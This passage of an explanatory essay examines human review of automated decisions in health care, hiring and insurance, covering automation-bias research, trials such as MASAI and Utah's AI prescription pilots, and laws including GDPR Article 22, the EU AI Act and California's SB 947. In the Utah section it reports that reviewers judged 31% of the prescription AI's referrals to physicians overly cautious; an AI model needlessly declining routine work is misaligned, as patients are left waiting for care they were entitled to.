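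The same researchers have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted the results, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each step. By October 2026 the analysis covered 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier one. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experimenters tested the AI by itself.

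The better of the software and the staff is a demanding standard for comparison, because an organisation may not know in advance which that is. The results also vary so much between experiments that the average is not a reliable prediction for a particular hospital or personnel department. Still, they show that a second opinion can make decisions worse.

### Letting people adjust the answer

People may be more willing to use software if they can change its answer. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova tested this on 292 students at ETH Zurich in 2021, and summarise the results in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*. The students read short profiles of other people and predicted how well each had done in a mathematics test. They could get an estimate from a statistical model or from a human, and they knew that the two were equally accurate.

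When students had to accept the model's estimates unchanged, 66% chose to use the model. When they could adjust the estimates, that share rose by 7 percentage points, and they felt more confident in their predictions. But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to adjust badly wrong estimates than slightly wrong ones, and they tended to make smaller changes when they did adjust the badly wrong ones.

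A person can't recognise a large error without some idea of the right answer, and these students had only a short profile to work from. A recruiter who sees only the software's score and the CV it scored is in a similar position.

Greater use can make up for some lost accuracy, but probably not much. Suppose doctors are right 70% of the time by themselves and software is right 85% of the time. If 66% of doctors use the software and accept its answers, about 80% of all decisions are right. If letting doctors adjust its answers raises use to 73%, the doctors who use it must still be right about 83.6% of the time to match that. Their adjustments can lower accuracy by at most about 1.4 percentage points before patients as a whole are worse off.

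### Call workers who noticed wrong scores

Experienced staff with their own information can do much better than the students. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used public records to score each case from 1 to 20. The tool labeled the highest-risk cases "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close one without an investigation.

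The county later discovered that a technical fault had turned some of the records sent to the model into zeros, so the screen sometimes displayed the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* and compared them with what the workers had seen and done.

Workers investigated 66% of cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those given the label by mistake. They were even better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. When a case should have had the mandatory label, they were about equally likely to investigate it regardless of the score they saw.

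The results of the investigations suggest that the workers were right. In that middle band, social workers offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families.

After the workers got the tool, they investigated more of the high-risk cases and fewer of the low-risk ones, while the overall share they investigated stayed at about 45%. So they used the score when it was roughly right and often set it aside when it was wrong, as an organisation would want a reviewer to do.

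De-Arteaga and colleagues could not run an experiment on child abuse reports, so they can only suggest why this worked. The workers heard the call and could open the original records, which were correct even when the model's copy was not. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. Workers hired later might lack that skill, like the trainee radiologists who read every scan with software.

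The result also has limits as evidence for human review. Workers still investigated more than half of the cases that were mislabelled as mandatory, and except in the highest band they did not clearly notice scores that were too high. A "wrong" score means one that differed from what the model should have calculated, so the study shows that people can catch corrupted data, but not that they would beat the model when its data were sound. Still, software for hiring and claims can have the same kind of fault, and a reviewer who can see the original documents is a reasonable defence against it.

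### Judging before seeing the advice

An organisation can make reviewers form their own opinion before they see the software's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this design in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with others that made participants wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it. They call these cognitive forcing functions, because the designs interrupt the habit of accepting an answer without thinking about it.

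Participants who used these designs accepted wrong suggestions less often than those who saw only a suggestion and an explanation. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy thinking hard, but participants liked the most effective designs least. A hospital that introduces such a system should expect complaints and not treat them as evidence that the system has failed.

The "safety net" in the German screening programme works on this principle, because it alerts the radiologist only after she has judged a scan clear. An alert can make her reconsider, but the lack of one cannot stop her from noticing a cancer. The safety net gives less protection against false alarms, since most of the alerts that radiologists accepted were false.

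Recording a first opinion does not always stop reviewers from abandoning it. The pathologists who estimated tumour cells had also judged the samples without AI, and they still sometimes replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one.

The main drawback of having a recruiter judge applications before seeing the software's scores is the time it takes. If she must do this for all 10,000 applications, the software saves her no work. Hiding the scores for a random sample would be more practical. The employer could then compare her decisions on that sample with those she makes when she sees the scores, and learn how much the scores influence her.

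### Explanations, confidence scores and warnings

Vaccaro and colleagues found in their 2024 analysis that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. In the 2026 update, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The researchers treat this association as exploratory, and they do not report one for gains over whichever performs better alone, the person or the AI.

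Both results make sense if explanations mostly persuade people to follow the AI. When the AI is usually right, persuasion lowers *f* and results improve. Persuasion doesn't improve *d* unless the explanation also exposes the AI's mistakes, which is most likely when it contains something the reviewer can check. A claims doctor who reads "No physiotherapy in the record" can look for a letter about physiotherapy. A fluent paragraph on why most back pain improves without surgery may be true, but it gives her no way to discover that this patient has already had six weeks of treatment.

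The EDPS recommends that systems display a confidence score, so that reviewers know which recommendations to doubt. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that these scores had no significant effect. A confidence score helps only if it is lower when the software is wrong. In Allegheny County, a score calculated from the same faulty records might have been high even when the software was wrong.

Warnings have worked better, raising physicians' scores in the 2026 trial of ChatGPT-5.1, but the researchers had planted errors in half of the cases. When *e* is 50%, review reduces errors whenever *d* is greater than *f*, so almost anything that makes doctors more suspicious of the right cases will help. The same warnings could do harm in a clinic where the software is wrong 1% of the time, if they led doctors to reject even a few more good recommendations in every hundred.

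### Training and planted errors

Training seems to reduce errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong automated instruction, more than errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the system did not flag. In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues taught some participants in a flight simulation about automation bias, which reduced only their errors of commission. This may be because people learn to question an instruction in front of them more easily than they learn to keep looking when nothing prompts them.

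Seeing an automated aid fail may teach reviewers more than a lecture. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) let some trainees see an aid make mistakes during practice. Those trainees later checked its advice more thoroughly, although many still did not check everything they should have. The physicians in Pakistan still accepted some of the planted errors after their 20-hour course.

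De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest training staff to read the original records themselves. This seems more promising for claims and hiring than general warnings about AI, because a reviewer who knows that software can be wrong still needs to know how to tell when it is.

An organisation can also plant errors among the real cases. Airports similarly insert fake images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, to keep security staff alert and measure how many they find. An insurer could add wrong recommendations to a claims doctor's queue and withdraw them before they took effect. Nobody seems to have tested this much on claims doctors or recruiters, so its effect on their attention is uncertain.

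Planted errors are still useful as the most direct way to estimate *d*. A precise estimate needs many cases. If a doctor catches 8 of 20 planted errors, the best guess for *d* is 40%, but the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 20% to 64%. The errors must also resemble the ones the software makes. A doctor who spots a hip replacement approved for a broken wrist may still miss the physiotherapy letter. Counting only caught errors would reward a doctor who rejects everything, so the insurer also has to check her other overrides.

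None of this will help much if managers penalise reviewers for disagreeing with the system. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that people are less prone to automation bias when they are accountable to others for their decisions. That accountability helps the insurer only if reviewers are judged on accuracy rather than speed.

### A second reader

Adding a second reviewer can reduce errors or increase them, depending on whether either reviewer can override a recommendation alone or both must agree. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases with 100 errors, if each reviewer catches 40% of the errors and the two judge independently, at least one of them will catch 64%, since both miss 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. Both will catch only 16%. The same arithmetic applies to the correct recommendations that they reject.

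| Who can override the software | Total errors if each reviewer wrongly overrides 2% | Total errors if each wrongly overrides 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 100 |
| One reviewer | 78 | 105 |
| Either of two reviewers | 72 | 124 |
| Two reviewers, but only if they agree | 84 | 86 |

When two reviewers are careful, they do best if either can override the automated decision. With less careful reviewers, that rule makes things much worse. Requiring both to agree makes their review useful instead of harmful, because it blocks most of their wrong overrides, though it also blocks many of their right ones. German breast screening uses a compromise in which either radiologist can refer a scan, but a conference decides whether to recall the woman.

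The figures are based on the optimistic assumption that the reviewers make independent mistakes. In Skitka's experiment, pairs who monitored the simulator together made about as many errors as people working alone. Two claims doctors who see the same recommendation and incomplete file tend to miss the same things.

A hospital can keep the judgements separate by using the software as another reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, so they could not defer to it, at least until the consensus conference. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the scan went to that conference even if neither radiologist had picked it out. Karin Dembrower and colleagues, who ran the study, found this method superior to conventional reading.

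### Dividing the cases

An organisation can send people the cases where they are most likely to help, instead of having them check every recommendation. Suppose software is wrong in 1% of 900 easy cases and 30% of 100 hard ones, for a total of 39 errors. A reviewer catches 40% of errors and overrides 2% of correct recommendations in both easy and hard cases.

If she reviews everything, the total rises to about 43 errors. She corrects about 16 but introduces about 19, nearly all of them in the easy cases, where there was little to correct. If she reviews only the hard cases, the total falls to about 28. She does a tenth of the work and could spend the time she saves reading the hard files more carefully.

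However, the software has to identify which cases are hard. The EDPS warns that automated systems often cannot detect when a case is beyond their competence, and may not hand it over even when they do. Somebody should therefore also check a random sample of the cases the software classed as easy.

Researchers have rarely studied dividing a task between a person and an AI in advance. Only three of the experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis did this, too few to draw a conclusion. In the 2026 update, some division of labour was associated with better results, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. The experiments differed in other ways too, so the division may not be the reason.

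The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial in which software determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and marked suspicious areas for them. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to the usual reading by two radiologists without AI. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

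The researchers waited two years to count interval cancers, because finding more cancers at screening does not prove that radiologists missed fewer dangerous ones. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The rate was 12% lower with AI, and the margin of uncertainty ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met their goal of showing that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher.

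Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases". Women in the trial had 82 interval cancers with the software and 93 without it, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The group screened with the software also had fewer large and aggressive interval cancers, which is encouraging, though the researchers offer those counts only as a description.

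Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant increase. But any extra cancer found at screening raises sensitivity, even one that would never have harmed the woman. Radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would not have appeared within two years. Many were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, so early treatment may well have helped, but only longer follow-up can show how often.

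Even interpreted cautiously, this is a good result. Radiologists did 44% less reading, specificity (the share of healthy women who correctly get the all-clear) was 98.5% in both groups, and there was no sign that missed cancers harmed more women. The trial cannot show whether the gain came from dividing the scans or from marking the suspicious areas, and it did not test leaving any woman's scan to the software alone.

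### Utah reduces review in stages

Utah is testing how much it can reduce physicians' involvement in simple prescriptions. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax the usual rules for a company while the state monitors the results.

Doctronic, one of the companies taking part, began renewing existing prescriptions in January 2026 from a list of about 190 drugs. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), physicians are to review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescription goes out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The system will then work alone, with a clinician involved only when its rules require it. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second stage as a check on 10% of cases.

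Fierce Healthcare also reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a physician did not approve a renewal, a second reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two thought the renewal was appropriate.

The higher figure is biased in the system's favor, because second physicians reviewed only the disagreements. They might also have questioned some of the renewals that the first physicians approved. Still, going by the figures, the second physician agreed with the AI in about two thirds of the disputed cases. If the second physicians were right, most of the first physicians' objections were mistaken, and their review added errors under the simple condition. But the first physicians had usually asked for more information, which is a small burden on a patient compared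 with taking an unsuitable drug, so their caution could still be worthwhile.

The AI referred the other 28% of cases to a physician, and the reviewers considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious. According to slides from the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. Agreement between clinicians is a useful benchmark because no system could agree with every physician when physicians disagree.

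In April, the state's medical licensing board, which had learned of the pilot only after it started, called for its immediate suspension. The state has since begun an independent evaluation and formed a working group with the board. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit yet. Nonalgorithmic, citing the public radio station KUER, reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests made by the end of September.

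Another company, Nolla Health, which started in October 2026, goes further than Doctronic because its AI issues new prescriptions. It treats mild to moderate acne in adults, using only creams and other topical drugs. A patient fills in a questionnaire and scans her face with her phone. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the three stages.

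| Stage | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Everyone later | A 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician |

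To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. It must also send the state monthly reports, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm from the AI's output.

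Reducing review as evidence accumulates is sensible, but these targets are weaker than they look. If none of the first 100 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 patients without one, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. Physicians also see the AI's prescription before they judge it, so a physician who approves everything out of habit helps the company meet the agreement target. The state could correct this by having some physicians choose a treatment from the scan and questionnaire before they see the AI's choice, then comparing the two.

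The monthly sample will not catch many errors either. Suppose the system issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, 1% of them are wrong, and the reviewing physician notices 40% of the errors she sees. The sample of 100 will contain about one wrong prescription, and in two months out of three she will find no errors.

This may be acceptable for acne. Patients can see whether the cream is working, have a weekly check-in and can message a physician at any time, which will reveal many mistakes without the sample. But someone whose blood pressure tablets no longer suit her may feel well and have no reason to ask for a physician when Doctronic renews them.

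## What do laws require of the human, and can those rules work?

Utah adjusts the amount of human review based on evidence of how well a system performs. Most laws fix the human's role in advance, and few require anyone to measure whether the reviewer catches errors.

| Rule | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | No significant decision by software alone, with exceptions | Since May 2018 |
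| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (UK) | A right to human intervention after most significant decisions by software alone | Since February 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | High-risk systems that people can oversee effectively | From December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the use |
| SB 1120 (California) | A licensed clinician's decision before an insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary | Since January 2025 |
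| AB 1979 (California) | Independent professional judgement when software informs a patient's care | From January 2027 |
| SB 947 (California) | No dismissal or discipline by software alone | From July 2027 |

### A right not to face software alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Such decisions are still allowed if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Using health data in these decisions requires stronger grounds.

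An employer might try to avoid these rules by having someone approve each decision without reading it. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case in which Uber had closed drivers' accounts after software flagged possible fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but it could not show that their role was much more than symbolic, so the court treated the decisions as automated.

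The EU's Court of Justice faced a harder case in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to banks. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving their score. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency explained its method only in outline. SCHUFA argued that Article 22 did not apply to it because the bank had made the decision.

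The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in the law, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated and SCHUFA could say it had not decided anything.

A hiring software vendor could be in the same position as SCHUFA if employers follow its scores closely. In Europe, the vendor may therefore need a better defense than saying that its customers make the decisions, as Workday has argued in the American case brought by Derek Mobley.

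But a biased tool can do harm even when recruiters mostly ignore it. An investigator would detect this harm by comparing hiring with and without the tool, but not by asking only how closely recruiters followed it.

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then loosened it in 2025. Software alone may now make most significant decisions, as long as the organisation tells people about it and lets them comment, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Decisions that use health data and other sensitive information remain more tightly restricted, so employers have gained more freedom than health insurers. The new law does not fully define "meaningful human involvement", but it counts a decision made without it as solely automated, which makes a token signature less useful as a defence.

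### A duty to make oversight possible

The EU's AI Act also regulates how companies build the software. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. Developers must also enable them to remain aware that they may rely too much on the system, a tendency the article calls automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

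High-risk uses include screening job applicants, deciding on promotions and dismissals, pricing life and health insurance, and deciding who is eligible for public health care. A private insurer's decision to refuse a claim is not on the list, although it can hurt a patient more than a higher premium would.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. Amendments made that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and insurance pricing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. One reason was that the technical standards setting out the details were late.

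The requirement that overseers have authority could be valuable. A case manager who risks her job by keeping patients in care longer than the software predicted has little authority to override it. The rule on automation bias is weaker, because even trained reviewers, such as the doctors in the Pakistani trial, can follow wrong advice. A developer could perhaps meet this rule with a warning and a training video, even if reviewers caught no more mistakes.

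### A named human decision-maker

California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, is more specific. Software may not refuse, delay or change care on the ground that it is medically unnecessary. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may do that, and they must first consider the patient's history and circumstances and the requesting doctor's recommendation. Insurers may still let software approve requests.

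SB 1120 also bars insurers from using software that relies only on data about groups. An insurer could not stop paying for a patient's nursing home care simply because similar patients had usually gone home by day 17. Because the clinician must consider the patient's history, a doctor who signs refusals in batches without opening the files would break the law. To prove this, a regulator would need to see records of which files the doctor opened and for how long.

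Many Californians get no protection from SB 1120. A 1974 federal law prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves, and these plans cover most Americans who get insurance through work. Medicare Advantage has its own federal rules. SB 1120's ban also applies only to refusals on medical grounds, so software can still reject a request because paperwork is missing.

Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas have also restricted the use of AI to refuse care, and legislators in other states, including Pennsylvania, have proposed similar bills. Under Arizona's law, the medical director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. This addresses automation bias more directly than a rule that only requires a doctor's signature, but it is harder to enforce, because a doctor who agrees with the software may have reached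 the same conclusion independently.

### Dismissal by software

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, will ban employers of every size from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss someone. The ban doesn't cover hiring. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes it as the first such ban in any American state.

If an employer relies primarily on software to make a decision, a person must corroborate it. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains that the reviewer must use the data behind the software's output or other relevant information, such as personnel files, work samples or witness interviews. The employer may not rely on output that the reviewer cannot corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

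The employer must then tell the employee that it relied primarily on software and that a person corroborated the result. The notice must name someone to contact. The employee can also ask for a description of the personal data that the software used.

The law rightly bars the employer from relying on the output if the reviewer finds nothing to support it. But a reviewer asked to corroborate a recommendation may look for evidence in its favour and stop after finding some. The law also seems to let the reviewer check the output against the data that produced it. If software recommends dismissing a warehouse worker because she scanned too few parcels, a manager who checks the scanning records will find the same low number. If her scanner was broken, he will learn this only by talking to her or her supervisor.

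The law has little effect if software is an important influence on a decision but not its primary basis. Employers will therefore want to describe their tools as one factor among several. An employee who suspects that software was the primary basis will find it hard to prove, since she gets the notice only if her employer accepts that it was.

Employers who break the law face a civil penalty of $500 per violation. If a proper review takes two hours of a manager's time at $50 an hour, skipping it saves $100. Counting only the fine, an employer that expects to be fined for fewer than one violation in five would save money by ignoring the rule. The state can also seek remedies such as reinstatement, which may be a stronger deterrent.

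CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) describes what the legislature removed from the bill before passing it. Earlier versions would have let workers sue for damages and obtain a copy of their last 12 months of data. The final version leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. It also covers "employees" instead of "workers" and no longer mentions "deactivation", the usual term for closing a gig worker's account. It would probably not protect drivers like those who won in Amsterdam unless they counted as employees.

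Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a similar bill, SB 7, in October 2025. It would have required human review of dismissals and disciplinary decisions made by AI, and Newsom called it "overly broad" (Elletson, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, 2025). He objected in particular to making employers notify people about even harmless tools. Business groups made a similar complaint about SB 947. The lobby group CalChamber said it contained "overly broad definitions or undefined standards" (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026).

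Newsom signed SB 947 anyway, on the last possible day. Politics, as well as the bill's narrower drafting, may have influenced his decision. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that union leaders had said their support for any presidential campaign would depend on nine AI bills, of which Newsom signed seven.

### Clinicians who disagree with the software

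AB 1979 requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed professionals keep their independent judgement when software informs a patient's care. It applies to AI that helps with decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care, but not to software that only books appointments or takes payments, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*. AB 1979 also bars AI from independently doing work that the law reserves for licensed professionals.

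Newsom vetoed a companion bill, AB 2575, which would have prohibited employers from retaliating against staff for exercising professional judgement in caring for patients, and let staff complain to the Labor Commissioner. It would also have prevented a developer or hospital from avoiding liability by pointing out that a clinician had failed to override the software.

That defence is legally called a superseding cause, a later event that breaks the link between someone's negligence and the harm. If faulty software recommends ten times the right dose, a tired nurse gives it, and the patient dies, the developer could argue that the nurse's failure to notice the error was the real cause. CalMatters (2026) notes that Californian law already prevents defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. Without AB 2575, a developer can still try to blame the nurse.

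The developer might still lose that argument. Courts are generally reluctant to treat a later mistake as a superseding cause if it was foreseeable, and decades of research on automation bias make it easy to foresee that a nurse will sometimes follow wrong advice. But a family would have to win this point in court, and the nurse could be blamed for years, which is the legal form of the moral crumple zone problem. According to National Nurses United (2026), supporters of the bill wanted to stop companies from using health workers as scapegoats.

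The California Hospital Association and its allies opposed AB 2575, telling the state senate in a letter that it would "bury clinicians in unworkable disclosure requirements" and "create perverse liability incentives". The version that reached the governor no longer contained the disclosure requirements, so only the second objection still applied. A hospital could reasonably worry about paying for harm that a careless doctor could easily have prevented. But the bill ruled out only one defence, and a patient would still have had to prove that the hospital or developer was at fault.

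Newsom gave a different reason. He said the bill would make the Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards that were beyond the office's expertise, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). That is a fair concern, because deciding whether a hospital punished a nurse for good judgement or for bad nursing requires medical knowledge. A future bill could have a medical or nursing board advise the commissioner. The objection does not apply to the liability rule, which the courts would have handled and the governor's message did not discuss.

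AB 1979 requires a hospital to take reasonable steps to preserve a nurse's judgement. A hospital that disciplines a nurse for overriding software may find it hard to show that it did so. But AB 1979 does not give the nurse the specific protection or the complaints procedure that AB 2575 offered.

Fear of liability can also distort what doctors do. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, people acting as jurors were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer if AI had flagged the abnormality than if AI had missed it too. A doctor who rejects a correct alarm may therefore be in more legal danger than one who accepts a false alarm and orders an unnecessary scan. The two radiologists in the aneurysm study who felt obliged to follow up anything the software marked had reason to worry.

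Europe is closer to what AB 2575 proposed. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules that expressly cover software. A manufacturer remains fully liable for harm from a defective product even if someone else's act or omission contributed to the harm. A patient injured by defective diagnostic software could claim from its maker even if a doctor should have noticed the mistake. The rules cover injury, damaged property and lost data, so they would not help someone who lost a job.

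### Other states and the federal government

In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law on AI in decisions about matters such as jobs, insurance and health care. It gave people a right to appeal to a human where this was technically feasible. Legislators replaced it in 2026, before it took effect, with a narrower law that is due to start in January 2027. The new law still provides for human review after an adverse decision. Connecticut, Virginia and California have set up independent AI auditing systems, according to WilmerHale.

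In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, but that December President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so employers and insurers must still comply with them unless Congress or a court overrides them. In late September 2026, while Newsom was considering California's bills, leading AI executives met Trump and endorsed self-regulation.

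### What Ben Green found

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan makes the most influential case against relying on rules like these. He surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance and papers about two controversial American risk-scoring tools. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". The survey predates California's laws and the final AI Act, which use similar ideas.

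Green's first finding is that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. Restrictions on solely automated decisions often have no effect, because a person already makes the final decision in most high-stakes government systems. In the others, an agency can avoid the restriction by adding a person to approve the results.

Giving people discretion doesn't guarantee better decisions. Green cites evidence that American judges often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, which put more people in jail. Judges were also often harsher on Black defendants than on White defendants with the same risk score. London police, by contrast, trusted face recognition too much, judging its matches correct three times as often as they were.

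None of the policies that require "meaningful" oversight define it precisely. Green identifies three common elements: reviewers can disagree with the software, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information. Each has problems in practice. People tend to override algorithms in ways that make decisions worse. Explanations can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations. People who see a risk score give more weight to risk and less to everything else, often without noticing.

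Some official guidance suggests that a decision should count as automated if the reviewer almost always agrees with the software. This can encourage bad overrides, even though it seems sensible. Suppose software is wrong in 10 of 1,000 cases, and a regulator expects reviewers to override at least 50. A reviewer who caught all 10 errors would still have to reject 40 correct recommendations. Green argues that an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that nobody trusts without frequent overrides.

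The second finding is that requiring human oversight makes faulty systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is circular. If a score never changes a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it does, the court's worries about its accuracy and fairness still apply.

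Oversight can also let an organisation take credit for the software and avoid blame for its mistakes. Austria's public employment service used an algorithm to help decide what support to offer jobseekers. The service promoted the algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics pointed out its limits, the service described the output as only a "second opinion" for staff to review.

### Institutional oversight and the replies to it

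Green proposes institutional oversight, in which a government agency must justify an algorithm before using it. He does not want to remove the human without making other changes.

The agency would first publish a written report. Some uses, such as face recognition by the police, might be unacceptable however accurate they were. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could make decisions that require little discretion largely by itself. If a decision requires a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, only people should make it. In mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the agency should add the algorithm only if rigorous research shows that it helps.

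If the agency planned to have people oversee the algorithm, it would need evidence that they could. Researchers would start with quick, cheap laboratory experiments on ordinary people, and then test the staff who would use the system. After launch, the agency would monitor how staff responded to the algorithm, for example by checking whether their overrides favoured one racial group. Green found no policy that required tests of people and algorithms together before launch.

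The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Green models this requirement on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must publish a report and get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

One could object that Green's conclusion about human reviewers is too sweeping, since he acknowledges that child welfare workers in Allegheny County noticed many wrong scores. But Vaccaro and colleagues later found that adding a person improves results on some tasks and worsens them on others, so it is reasonable to expect an organisation to show that its reviewers help.

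Green also judges oversight mainly by whether it prevents errors and bias. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), the legal scholar Johann Laux distinguishes a human who corrects a system's decision from one who must act before there is any decision. A clinician acting under SB 1120 is the second kind, since an insurer cannot refuse care as medically unnecessary until she decides. Even if she catches few mistakes, the law might be worth having because it makes a professional answerable to the patient. This argument holds only if she has the time and authority to decide for herself.

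Public approval can also make a bad system look legitimate. A council might approve a fraud detector after reading an optimistic report, and officials could then blame the council for the detector's errors. Most voters will never apply for the benefits, so they may not examine the report carefully. Green's proposal is still better than assuming oversight works, because the agency has to publish evidence that its critics can check.

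It is less clear how the proposal would apply to private companies, because they have no city council. A regulator could fill that role, and so could a union in some workplaces. SB 947 exempts employees whose union contract expressly waives the law and provides certain other protections, including some concerning AI. A union could therefore ask for evidence about a tool before agreeing to a waiver, but most American workers do not belong to a union. The new state auditing systems might also help if auditors test the human reviewers as well as the software.

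Individuals need a way to challenge decisions even when there is institutional oversight. SB 947's notice and the GDPR's right to contest a decision can both help them do this.

### Rules aimed at automation bias

Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier ask whether the law should regulate automation bias itself instead of requiring only awareness of it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), they argue that the AI Act focuses too much on developers, because the bias also depends on how and where people use the system. They propose that the technical standards under the act refer to the current state of research, so that the requirements can change as the evidence improves.

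A developer can design a clear screen, but the hospital or insurer decides how many cases a reviewer must finish in a day. A law could ban both quotas that leave too little time to read a file and targets that penalise reviewers for disagreeing with the software. Investigators could check compliance with these rules from company records, without guessing what a reviewer was thinking. A minimum reading time would be easier to evade, because a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else.

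Prohibiting automation bias in individual decisions would be much harder. If a claims doctor follows one wrong recommendation, a court cannot easily tell whether she deferred to the software or made the same mistake independently. Even if she deferred, she may have been reasonable to do so given the software's record. A legal duty not to be biased could also frighten doctors into rejecting good advice.

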